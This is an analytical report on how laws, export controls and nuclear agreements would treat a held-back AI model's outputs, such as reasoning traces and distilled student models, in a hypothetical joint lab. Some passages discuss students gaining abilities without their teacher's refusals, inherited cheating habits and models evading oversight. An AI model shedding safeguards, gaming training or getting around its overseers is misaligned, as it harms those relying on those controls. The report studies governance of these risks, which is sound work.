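The classification mattered because a large developer could not deploy a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Before deploying, the developer also needed a written safety protocol that described how it would test whether someone could use the model to create another frontier model in a way that raised that risk. A model that writes training data is an obvious one to test for this.

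### The $5 million student

The 2025 text also treated some student models as frontier models. It defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. A student qualified if training its teacher took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, and if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. The clause did not require the teacher to be on the market, so a student of an unreleased model could qualify.

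The compute cost was the market price of the computing used in a model's "final training run". For the engineers' 32-billion-parameter student, that cost depends on which run counts as final. Suppose the student began as an open model trained on 20 trillion tokens, and that a chip rents for $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
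| One pass through the 800,000 traces | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1,070 | $3,200 |
| The open model's original training | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million | $8 million |

The student falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 1,500 if only the run on the traces counts, but exceeds it if the original training counts. The word "final" fits the first reading better, and under that reading the clause would have missed nearly all cheap distillation. The student in *s1*, which recovered 70% of its teacher's lead in competition maths with about seven chip-hours of training, would have cost around $20.

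The clause had other gaps. It covered only supervised learning, so it would have missed a student that learned from a held-back judge's scores through reinforcement learning. It would also have missed a student of a student, because the teacher had to qualify through its own training compute. And the Act didn't specify how to measure "similar or equivalent capabilities". DeepSeek's smallest student came fairly close to its teacher on one maths test but was far behind it in programming, so a court would have had to decide which test mattered.

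### What the 2026 amendment removed

Neither clause is in the amended Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment making those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), replaces the whole 2025 article with a new one.

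Under the new article, a developer deploys a frontier model by giving a third party access to use, change or copy it, or to build it into other software. The developer's own use of the model no longer counts as deployment. The article drops the definition of knowledge distillation and the $5 million threshold, and defines a frontier model as any broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever it cost. It has no equivalent of the ban on deployments that would create an unreasonable risk, and it lowers the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

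Wiley's summary describes the result as closer to California's law. Lawmakers may just have preferred wording that companies already had to follow in another state, so the result doesn't show that they considered synthetic data and decided it was harmless.

### California's law and the bill in Congress

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) summarises the law's definition of "deploy" as giving a third party the model, except to develop or evaluate it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would set national rules, defines the term similarly but adds that the model must be available in interstate or foreign commerce.

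These definitions distinguish live access to a model from files of its outputs. If the joint lab let a member government query the held-back model, that would be deployment. Connecting the model to the government's training program to grade the student's attempts would probably also be deployment, since the government would be using the model even though it received only scores. If the lab instead sent 800,000 of the model's traces on a disk, that would not be deployment. Yet the government would have every reason to ask for the disk, because the student could learn as much from it and the lab could never cut off access.

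The exception for evaluators creates another loophole. In New York's law and the federal bill, it applies when the "primary purpose" of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. It rightly covers a safety institute that spends a month testing a held-back model. But if the institute kept all the answers, it would have a training set, and the lab could still argue that evaluation was the main purpose. A joint lab that borrowed this exception would need a separate rule about what evaluators may keep.

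The federal bill lets a developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations, for security or national security reasons, delay publishing its report on the model, but the developer must still send the report to the Commerce Department. Secret access for a government therefore still counts as deployment. This is a sensible provision for a joint lab to copy, since its members may well want to use models without telling the public.

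### Why a small student escapes

New York's law and the federal bill count the computing used for a model's original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't lower the total by splitting one large training run into several small ones. This does little about distillation, because neither text mentions the computing used to train the teacher model or generate the training data.

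On the assumptions above, the engineers' student took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations in all, or 4% of the 10²⁶ threshold. A model of that size would have to train on over 500 trillion tokens to reach it. Because the student isn't a frontier model, the lab could publish the student's weights without New York's law or the federal bill treating that as deployment. Releasing the student also wouldn't make the teacher available.

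If the member government instead fine-tuned a large open model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the result would be a frontier model even if the government had used only a thousand of the lab's traces, or none. It's less clear that the government would count as its developer, because New York's definition depends on how much computing that person used. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies which only host models made by others, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, but fine-tuning is somewhere between those activities and training a model.

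AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. The federal bill would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the rules to small, capable student models.

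The bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 is still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan instead outlined a revised version, which would expand outside verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to the same outlet's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce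 it, and its definition of "deploy" could change when they do.

### Rules for internal use that don't call it deployment

New York's amended Act still regulates internal use, even though its definition of deployment no longer includes "use". A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which has to explain how the developer reviews its safety assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. The developer must send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule.

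The federal bill would also require the largest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards. The assessment would cover internal use as well as releases.

Both texts may also cover some outputs. Their definitions of catastrophic risk include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but exclude information that a model outputs if people could already find it in similar form elsewhere. That exclusion would be pointless unless other outputs could create a catastrophic risk. For instance, if the lab's held-back model designed a new pathogen, the lab would have to consider the danger under its framework, even though publishing the design would not be deployment.

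However, a lab could follow this approach without giving its board any say over a particular transfer, because the duties are only to assess and report. A quarterly summary might reach the regulator two months after the traces reached the member government, when nobody could recall them. The security duties also cover weights, not outputs. New York requires frameworks to address the theft or unauthorised transfer of unreleased weights, but has no matching requirement for traces.

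### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system in their work, so a lab that runs its own system is one. The developer of a general-purpose model takes on duties when it places the model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

Article 2(1)(c), however, extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it. This closes a loophole, described in Recital 22 of the Act's explanatory preamble, in which a European company could hire a contractor abroad to run a high-risk system and send back the results. The Act might therefore cover a joint lab in the United States that sent traces to the Netherlands, one of the founding members in the Forethought draft, even if nobody in Europe could query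 the model.

But a lab can be within the Act's scope and still have few duties under it. Many of the Act's requirements apply to systems for particular purposes, such as screening job applicants, and proving theorems isn't one of them. The article also refers to AI systems, while the duties for general-purpose models depend on placing the model on the market. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research, "including their output". The lab could plausibly use this exemption for its proofs, but it would have more trouble using it for traces that a government wanted for a model its ministries would use.

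Recital 97 of the Act comes closest to addressing how to classify a held-back model's internal work. It lifts the duties for general-purpose models when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on these models list internal use that fails either condition as an example of placing a model on the market.

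A company might never release its best model but use it to write the training data for the model it sells. It could not have made the product as good without the unreleased model, so one can argue that the internal process was essential and that the unreleased model is on the market too. This reading would cover Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta used to train Maverick and never released.

There are reasons to doubt this argument. A recital helps to interpret a law but can't create duties by itself, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Training data is used to make the finished product, and Maverick runs without Behemoth. "Essential for providing" a service more naturally describes a model that runs in the background each time a customer makes a request. The argument is stronger for hosted judging, where the held-back model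 must keep running for the recipient, than for a finished file.

The Act is more explicit about synthetic data in its rule on training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in that total. The American texts don't mention it. Counting it makes little difference for the engineers' student, however. Generating 8 billion tokens with a trillion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10²² operations, at two operations per parameter per token. This raises the student's total from 38% to 39% of the threshold, or just under 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

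The same calculation applies to the member government. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on the duties of a provider if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The government's fine-tuning would use about half of one percent, even if the compute used to write the traces counts. Writing traces takes little compute compared with training a model that can write them, so rules based on compute miss most of what makes the traces valuable.

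### Company safety policies

AI companies have their own policies for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. They revise these policies often, so the 2025 versions are better evidence of how companies have drafted such rules than of what any company must do today.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and during development as well for models with Critical capability. A Critical model therefore needs safeguards even if OpenAI only uses it internally. The framework's examples of what it covers include significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally and distilled models with unexpectedly high capabilities.

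That last example suggests that a student doesn't automatically inherit its teacher's rating, because OpenAI looks at what the student can do. This fits the company's later decision to protect GPT-6.1 Terra as a Critical model because Terra itself had met the threshold. Rating each student separately makes sense for dangerous abilities, which a small student may not acquire, but it protects less well against inherited habits. Khalifa and colleagues showed with their cheating students that a test straight after distillation can miss a habit that appears only in later training.

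Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 extended its safety reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployments, but only for models that could greatly speed up AI research. The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force that year separated deployment safeguards, which limit misuse of a model, from security safeguards, which protect its weights from theft. Anthropic could be required to apply security safeguards to a model it hadn't released.

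These policies focus on controlling who can use a model and preventing its theft. Companies protect outputs mainly through their terms of service, and both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. Those terms protect a company from its rivals but don't cover a developer that hands over the traces itself, as the joint lab would.

### The rules applied to the three requests

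The table assumes that each rule applied to the joint lab, and that the student has 32 billion parameters and began as an open model.

| Rule | 300 published proofs | 800,000 traces for a member government | Release of the student's weights | Internal use of the held-back model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 2025 text (repealed) | Writing them is deployment, unless it was part of an evaluation | Writing them is deployment | Deployment of a frontier model only if its compute cost is above $5 million | Deployment, except for developing that model, evaluating models or complying with the law |
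| RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | Not deployment | Not deployment | Not deployment, because the student is too small to be a frontier model | Not deployment, but large developers must assess and report the risks |
| California's SB 53 | Not deployment | Not deployment | Not deployment of the teacher | Not deployment, but large developers must assess the risks |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Not deployment | Not deployment | Not deployment, for the same reason as in New York | Not deployment, but the largest developers would need outside assessment |
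| EU AI Act | Possibly in scope if people use them in the EU, but the research exemption may apply | Possibly in scope; arguably places the teacher on the market if the traces are essential to a product | Places the student on the market if the release is commercial and reaches the EU | Exempt from the model duties if purely internal, not essential to a product or service, and harmless to people's rights |
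| OpenAI's framework, 2025 version | No separate rule | No separate rule | Depends on the student's own capabilities | Safeguards required at the Critical level |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 version | No separate rule | No separate rule | Depends on the student's own capabilities | Review of large-scale use if the model could greatly speed up AI research |

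## How do export and nuclear controls treat what a controlled item produces?

AI laws mostly focus on who gets to use a model, but governments have spent much longer deciding how to treat the products of chips, reactors and laboratories. Export controls require a licence before certain goods, software or know-how go abroad. The simplest case is shipping a physical object, but officials have since had to deal with harder ones. A US rule of November 2026 covers the remote use of chips that stay where they are. Nuclear agreements cover the plutonium that a reactor makes after it is sold. In 2012, the Dutch government required a licence for a scientific paper. Nobody designed these controls for model outputs, but a joint lab could copy where each one draws the line.

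### Remote use of chips that never move

For years, the US did not count remote computing as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most US export controls, took that view in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasoning that a company renting out computing power isn't "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

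The bureau treated hosted software in much the same way. Letting foreigners use a program on an American server was not an export, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. By that reasoning, hosted access to a held-back model would not be an export either.

This apparently let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on the most advanced American chips, which they could not lawfully buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips.

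The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the sender knew.

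TPP stands for total processing performance. It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For NVIDIA's H100 chip, that gives:

$$1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$$

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it gives these companies the use of 758 H100s, according to the National Law Review. The threshold applies to the combined total for linked data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as a single whole. If two linked sites each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies, each is below the threshold, but together they provide about 12.7 million TPP and need a licence.

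The rule can also apply to a chip long after it arrives, because the bureau treats a data centre's switch to a restricted use as a transfer, even though the hardware hasn't moved. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence is also needed when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for the listed companies. A developer in Singapore could therefore need a licence to train a student model for a Chinese company, even if that company never logs in.

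The main exception covers systems that only recommend products or content to users. It doesn't extend to systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

A joint lab could adopt much of this for hosted access and hosted judging. Its treaty could count remote use as deployment, add up access through different routes, and require a new decision when a recipient's purpose changes. The lab would need to write its own rules because the US rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and no founder in the Forethought draft is on the list of restricted countries.

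The threshold is much less useful for traces. The table shows how long some tasks from the invented case would take on 757 H100s, which is just under the limit, at the chip speed assumed earlier.

| Task | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train the 32-billion-parameter student on the 800,000 traces | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.4 hours |
| Write the traces with a trillion-parameter model | 1.6 × 10²² | 15 hours |
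| Train a 32-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | About 5 months |
| Train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold | 10²⁶ | About 10 years |

Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the second task might take several days. Even so, a limit that makes training a frontier model from scratch very slow would hardly delay anyone who already had the traces. The limit works on computing power because a data centre has to keep supplying it and can stop, whereas someone who has a file no longer depends on the supplier.

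### The argument over legal authority

The bureau extended its controls by regulation, and several law firms question whether it had the power to do so. WilmerHale reads the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the bureau its authority, as unclear on this point. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Congress described as expanding the bureau's authority to cover cloud computing. The House of Representatives passed the bill, as reported in Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but it has not become law.

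If the bureau needed that bill, part of its new rule may be invalid. But supporting the bill doesn't prove that existing law is insufficient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as an attempt to clarify that export controls cover some remote access, which is compatible with the bureau already having had that power.

The bureau also claims that some of these services were already illegal. A 2023 rule restricted chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The bureau now reads that phrase to cover a data centre whose exclusive or main remote user is such a company, where "main" means using more than half the computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about earlier arrangements contestable. Law firms have a reason to argue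 this, because they advise the companies that would have to pay for any violations, but the bureau's claim does fit poorly with its earlier advice.

Politics may also have played a part. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided.

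A joint lab could easily have the same argument. Its board might let one member take reasoning traces for a year, then decide, after the member has finished training a student model on them, that "deploy" had always included taking training data. The member could fairly complain that it had relied on the earlier reading.

### Model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The earlier rule had come closer to the joint lab's problem because it treated the weights of advanced models as something a company could export. It added them to the list of controlled items under a new entry, 4E091, which covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations unless their weights were openly published.

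The rule also covered weights produced outside the US with American chips, so it extended from American technology to chips, and from chips to the models produced with them. It did not cover the models' answers, so a company that kept the weights at home could export as many answers as it liked without needing a licence under 4E091. The engineers' student model would also have been too small to fall under the entry.

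Officials reviewing licence applications were to weigh the destination, the amount of computing power or the model's performance, and the security measures the recipient had accepted, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). A board could ask the same questions about a file of traces. But the rule offers no evidence of how well those questions work in practice, because the bureau announced shortly before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

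### Foreign goods made with American technology

The November rule kept an older control, the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that other countries make with American technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a chip made entirely abroad, with no American parts, may still need an American licence if its makers used American design software or machines designed in the US.

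The rule generally applies to a product only if the maker used technology, software or equipment that the rule names, the finished product is of a kind the rule covers, and it is going to a listed destination or buyer.

US regulations define a direct product as the "immediate" product of the technology, which would normally limit control to one step of production. The Bureau of Industry and Security has extended control further where it saw a need. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two rules for chipmaking machines. Under these rules, a single American chip inside a foreign machine can bring the whole machine under US control, according to Mondaq. Advanced AI chips also remain controlled once inside a foreign server, according to the National Law Review (2026).

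Reasoning traces would be the immediate product of a held-back model. A student model trained on them would be a second step away, and a model trained on that student's outputs would be a third. If a joint lab's treaty borrowed the phrase "direct product", it would need to specify how many steps it covers. Without a limit, it could cover most of the world's models, since outputs spread across the web and into other developers' training data.

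Controls on a product can also bind people who had no part in making it. In May 2025, the bureau announced a presumption that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had been made or sold without a required American licence. Anyone who uses, sells, finances or services one may therefore be breaking US law, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). A joint lab could similarly forbid its members to use any student model trained on stolen traces.

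Proving a breach would be much harder, though, because a student model may carry no sign of its teacher, while an Ascend chip has a model number and comes from a known company. The US also has unusual power to enforce its rule, because most advanced chip factories depend on American tools. A joint lab would have no such power over a developer outside its member countries.

### Plutonium from a supplied reactor

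Nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem decades ago. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a bomb. A country that sold the reactor and the uranium would have no say over the plutonium unless the contract gave it one.

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear cooperation agreements to include conditions that cover both what the US supplies and material "produced through the use of" it. A partner without nuclear weapons must accept international inspections and promise not to use the material for explosives. It needs American consent to pass the material to another country or to reprocess spent fuel, which is how plutonium is extracted. If the partner tests a bomb, the US can demand the return of both its supplies and the plutonium made with them.

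Officials call these conditions obligations, and they track them by the kilogram. As a simplified example, suppose a reactor from the US takes in 20 tonnes of uranium, a quarter of it from Australia, and the spent fuel contains 200 kilograms of plutonium.

| Plutonium | Australian obligation | American obligation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, in proportion to the Australian uranium | Yes | Yes |
| 150 kg | No | Yes |

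Australia's share is proportional to its share of the uranium in the fuel, which its safeguards office calls the proportionality principle. The American obligation covers all 200 kilograms because all of it came from the American reactor.

If the operator then stores this plutonium with 300 kilograms that carry no obligations, nobody can tell which atoms came from where. The safeguards office applies an equivalence principle. The ledger records that 50 of the 500 kilograms are under Australian obligation, and any 50 kilograms of the same quality can count as those 50. If the suppliers agree, countries can also exchange obligations on paper between equal amounts in different places.

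A recipient of traces could make many of the same promises. The member government could agree not to pass the file on, to ask before training a second model on it, and to apply the same conditions to the student model. Chip licences show how specific such conditions can be. US licence terms for sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, require the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

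The arithmetic is another matter. If the student began as an open model trained on 20 trillion tokens and then learned from 8 billion tokens of traces, a proportional rule would put only 0.04% of it under obligation:

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{9}}{20 \times 10^{12} + 8 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.0004$$

Yet training on a file of this kind closed 86% of the gap between the student and DeepSeek's teacher model in competition maths. And nobody can pick out the 0.04% of the student that the traces produced, because training on them can change all of its weights. The November chip rule avoids a similar problem by not applying US export law's usual exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small American component.

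I think the rule for the American reactor is a better guide than the rule for Australian uranium, because the reactor's supplier has rights over everything it produces, whatever fuel goes in. Section 123 has an even closer parallel for student models. If a partner uses sensitive nuclear know-how from the US to build its own plant, the plant and its products come under the same conditions as if the US had supplied them. A treaty could likewise treat a student model as though it had come from the joint lab, even if the member government did all the training.

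But nuclear promises are backed by physical checks, and text allows very few of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and taking that amount from a store would leave it 8 kilograms lighter. Checking the lab's stock would not reveal that someone had copied the 800,000 traces, because the lab would still have all of them.

Plutonium accounts aren't exact either. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, a 1% measurement error comes to 80 kilograms, ten times the agency's figure of 8 kilograms, so inspectors also use cameras and seals. Inspectors tracking text would have to rely on such measures almost entirely, because copying text leaves no shortfall to measure.

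The right to demand material back would also mean little for traces, since a government could return every disk and keep a copy. Nuclear obligations can end, for instance when a reactor has used up the material or someone has diluted it beyond recovery. Traces don't get used up, but they lose their value once open models catch up with the teacher model, so a treaty might give its conditions an expiry date. Conditions on plutonium don't need one, because its main isotope has a half-life of 24,000 years.

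### A licence to publish a paper

The Dutch case concerned only information. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The American journal *Science* wanted to publish the work. The European Union's list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, covered H5N1 and the know-how for producing it. The Dutch government decided that sending the paper abroad for publication would be an export.

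Erasmus MC applied for a licence in April 2012, under protest. The government granted it within days, and the paper came out in June. The hospital then went to court to argue that it had never needed a licence.

EU law exempts basic scientific research and information that is already public. It defines basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". In September 2013, a district court in Haarlem ruled that neither exemption applied. It found that making the virus airborne was a practical aim, and that the researchers had made their own choices, going beyond the published methods.

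An appeal court in Amsterdam set this ruling aside in 2015. It didn't decide whether the law allowed the government to require a licence for a paper, because the hospital had already received one and, the court reasoned, had nothing left to gain from the case. The case therefore shows only that a government has required such a licence.

The Haarlem court's view of basic research is hard to apply. Fouchier's team wanted to know whether H5N1 could become airborne in mammals, which is a question about nature, and they tested this by trying to make it happen. Most experiments involve a practical step like this, so few laboratory scientists could count on the exemption if such a step were enough to lose it. But exempting all research motivated by curiosity would allow instructions for making a dangerous virus to be published without official review.

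For a joint lab, the case shows that a text can need approval even when the thing it describes stays in secure storage. The speed of the licence is also encouraging, although officials had been discussing the paper for months. Dutch officials could check a list and see that H5N1 was on it, but no one has drawn up an equivalent list of model outputs for a joint lab to use. A list of subjects would miss the traces, since the danger in a file of maths solutions may lie in the model that someone trains on it.

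The exemption for basic research would cover most of the 300 proofs. It would also cover a proof that broke a widely used form of encryption, if the mathematicians were only trying to understand lattices. The traces would probably fall outside it, because the lab would be writing them to help a government build a model. But the exemption might apply if the lab wrote the same solutions for a study of how models reason, so a test based on purpose gives the lab an incentive to describe its purpose carefully.

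The exemption for public information is riskier to copy. Export law includes it because restricting what anyone can already read achieves little. If a joint lab adopted it without also controlling the decision to publish, the engineers could post all 800,000 traces online, and the member government could download them without making a request.

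## Should such transfers need the stricter vote?

The founders of a joint lab could write any of these controls into their treaty, so they have to decide which transfers should need the stricter vote. People have argued about related questions, such as how to govern a lab's internal use of its models and whether developers should distil other companies' models. The conclusions below about a joint lab's vote are drawn from those arguments and from the evidence on distillation. A writer cited for a premise holds that premise, but not necessarily the conclusion.

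In the invented case, six of the nine founding governments must agree to a deployment, while the United States can carry ordinary business alone.

### A student can bring the same risk

The main argument for including student models and training data runs as follows:

1. The stricter vote protects members from the harm that a deployed model could do.
2. A student that can do most of what the held-back model does can do most of the same harm.
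3. The lab can't recall a student's weights, or the data for training one, once outsiders have copies.
4. Releasing either should therefore need the same vote as deploying the held-back model.

Students have recovered most of their teachers' lead on some tests, and a student could even be more dangerous than its teacher. Developers surround a frontier model with refusals, monitoring and limits on access, and a student may learn the abilities without the safeguards. Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, write this as a pair of differences:

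$$\Delta\bigl(K(S),K(T)\bigr)\ \text{is small},\qquad \Delta\bigl(G(S),G(T)\bigr)\ \text{is not small}$$

Here $S$ is the student and $T$ is the teacher. $K$ is a model's useful capability, $G$ covers properties that keep it under control, such as consistent refusals, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two models. In short, "capability is more portable than control". The paper is purely theoretical and claims this pattern is common without measuring it. But it is consistent with Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment, in which a student gained hazardous chemistry skills from a safeguarded teacher's answers.

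The weak point is the phrase "most of". A student might match its teacher in maths but lack the hacking ability that made the board hold the teacher back. Critics of a broad rule could therefore argue that the lab should test each student's safety separately, and release it by simple majority vote if it passes.

They would be right about the testing, but that doesn't settle which vote to use. In MacAskill's draft, a model that passes every test still needs the stricter vote before deployment. Good results give members a reason to vote yes, and a student model should be treated the same way.

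For the traces, the lab can test only trial students, and the recipient may get more out of its own students. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which a model's users can go beyond what its developer tested. One is to let the model compute for longer. Using recursive self-aggregation, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting. Another is to build software around the model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw.

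Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what someone could get out of a model with given resources and time. A board should want to know the same about the traces, whichever vote it uses.

### Getting round the veto

Suppose the United States and four other founders want to deploy the held-back model, but they are one government short of the six needed. The United States then uses its majority to send the traces to one of the four, which trains a student model and puts it into service on its own computers. The result is close to the deployment that the other founders blocked, and their votes could not have stopped the transfer.

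One argument for requiring the stricter vote is that the majority could otherwise get around the veto that this vote gives smaller members over deployment. A transfer can have much the same effect as deployment, but under a narrow definition of deployment it would need only a simple majority. This matters most to the smaller founders, who have no real influence over ordinary business.

A narrow definition of deployment would remove the stricter vote that should still apply after a pause ends, when someone wants to release the model's abilities outside the lab. It wouldn't make it easier to restart work on the model, because a simple majority can already lift a pause under MacAskill's draft.

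The United States could object that it agreed to share a few decisions in return for running everything else, and that a longer list violates that agreement. That would be a fair objection to a rule covering every output. But adding training data to the list would be a small change, and the list arguably already covers releasing the engineers' student model, since releasing a model's weights is a major decision. Without some such addition, the other founders get much less from the agreement than they appear to.

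### A treaty that limits training instead

The founders could avoid arguing about "deployment" by controlling training, wherever it happens. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take this approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. None of the fifteen articles in their draft treaty mentions distillation by name, but the treaty covers it indirectly by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training runs.

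The draft requires no approval for training runs that use fewer than 10²² operations. For larger runs, the developer's government must report the run in advance and disclose all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. The table applies these limits to the invented case, with 8 billion tokens of traces.

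| Training run | Operations | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Open model with 32 billion parameters, one pass through the traces | 1.5 × 10²¹ | No report or approval |
| Open model with 1 trillion parameters, one pass | 4.8 × 10²² | Report, full disclosure of data, and approval by both countries' inspectors |
| The same model, three passes | 1.4 × 10²³ | Banned |
| New model with 32 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 20 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

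The member government's student model is in the top row. The draft lets anyone keep up to sixteen H100 chips together outside a monitored facility, and at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen could train this model in just over a day. A student trained on this file would have to be reported only if it had more than about 200 billion parameters.

One reason for the 10²² threshold is that models trained at that scale have so far seemed innocuous. That is good evidence about models trained entirely within the limit, but weaker evidence about a strong open model that learns from a better one using a fraction of the limit.

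The draft might also cover distillation through its restrictions on research into training methods that evade the thresholds or greatly reduce the computing needed. One country could argue that distilling a held-back model does this, and another could reply that using a technique from 2015 isn't research.

Unlike a joint lab's founders, Scher and colleagues want the world to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. They add that if a model could already cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would need to control how people run it as well as what they train. A joint lab that withholds a model because it is dangerous is in that position. By their reasoning, limiting the lab's training compute would not be enough, and someone would also have to control what the model writes.

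### Safety work produces outputs too

A lab has to study a paused model before it can safely end the pause. The model's test answers, its explanations of what went wrong and the bug fixes it writes are all outputs. If each one needed the consent of six governments, the pause would last longer, and members would know less about the model in the meantime.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design requires a lot of reporting. Technical staff report to the board, the internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team. They report on a regular schedule, whenever the project scales up its computing by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time for critical warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Nine governments could not vote on each warning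 that quickly.

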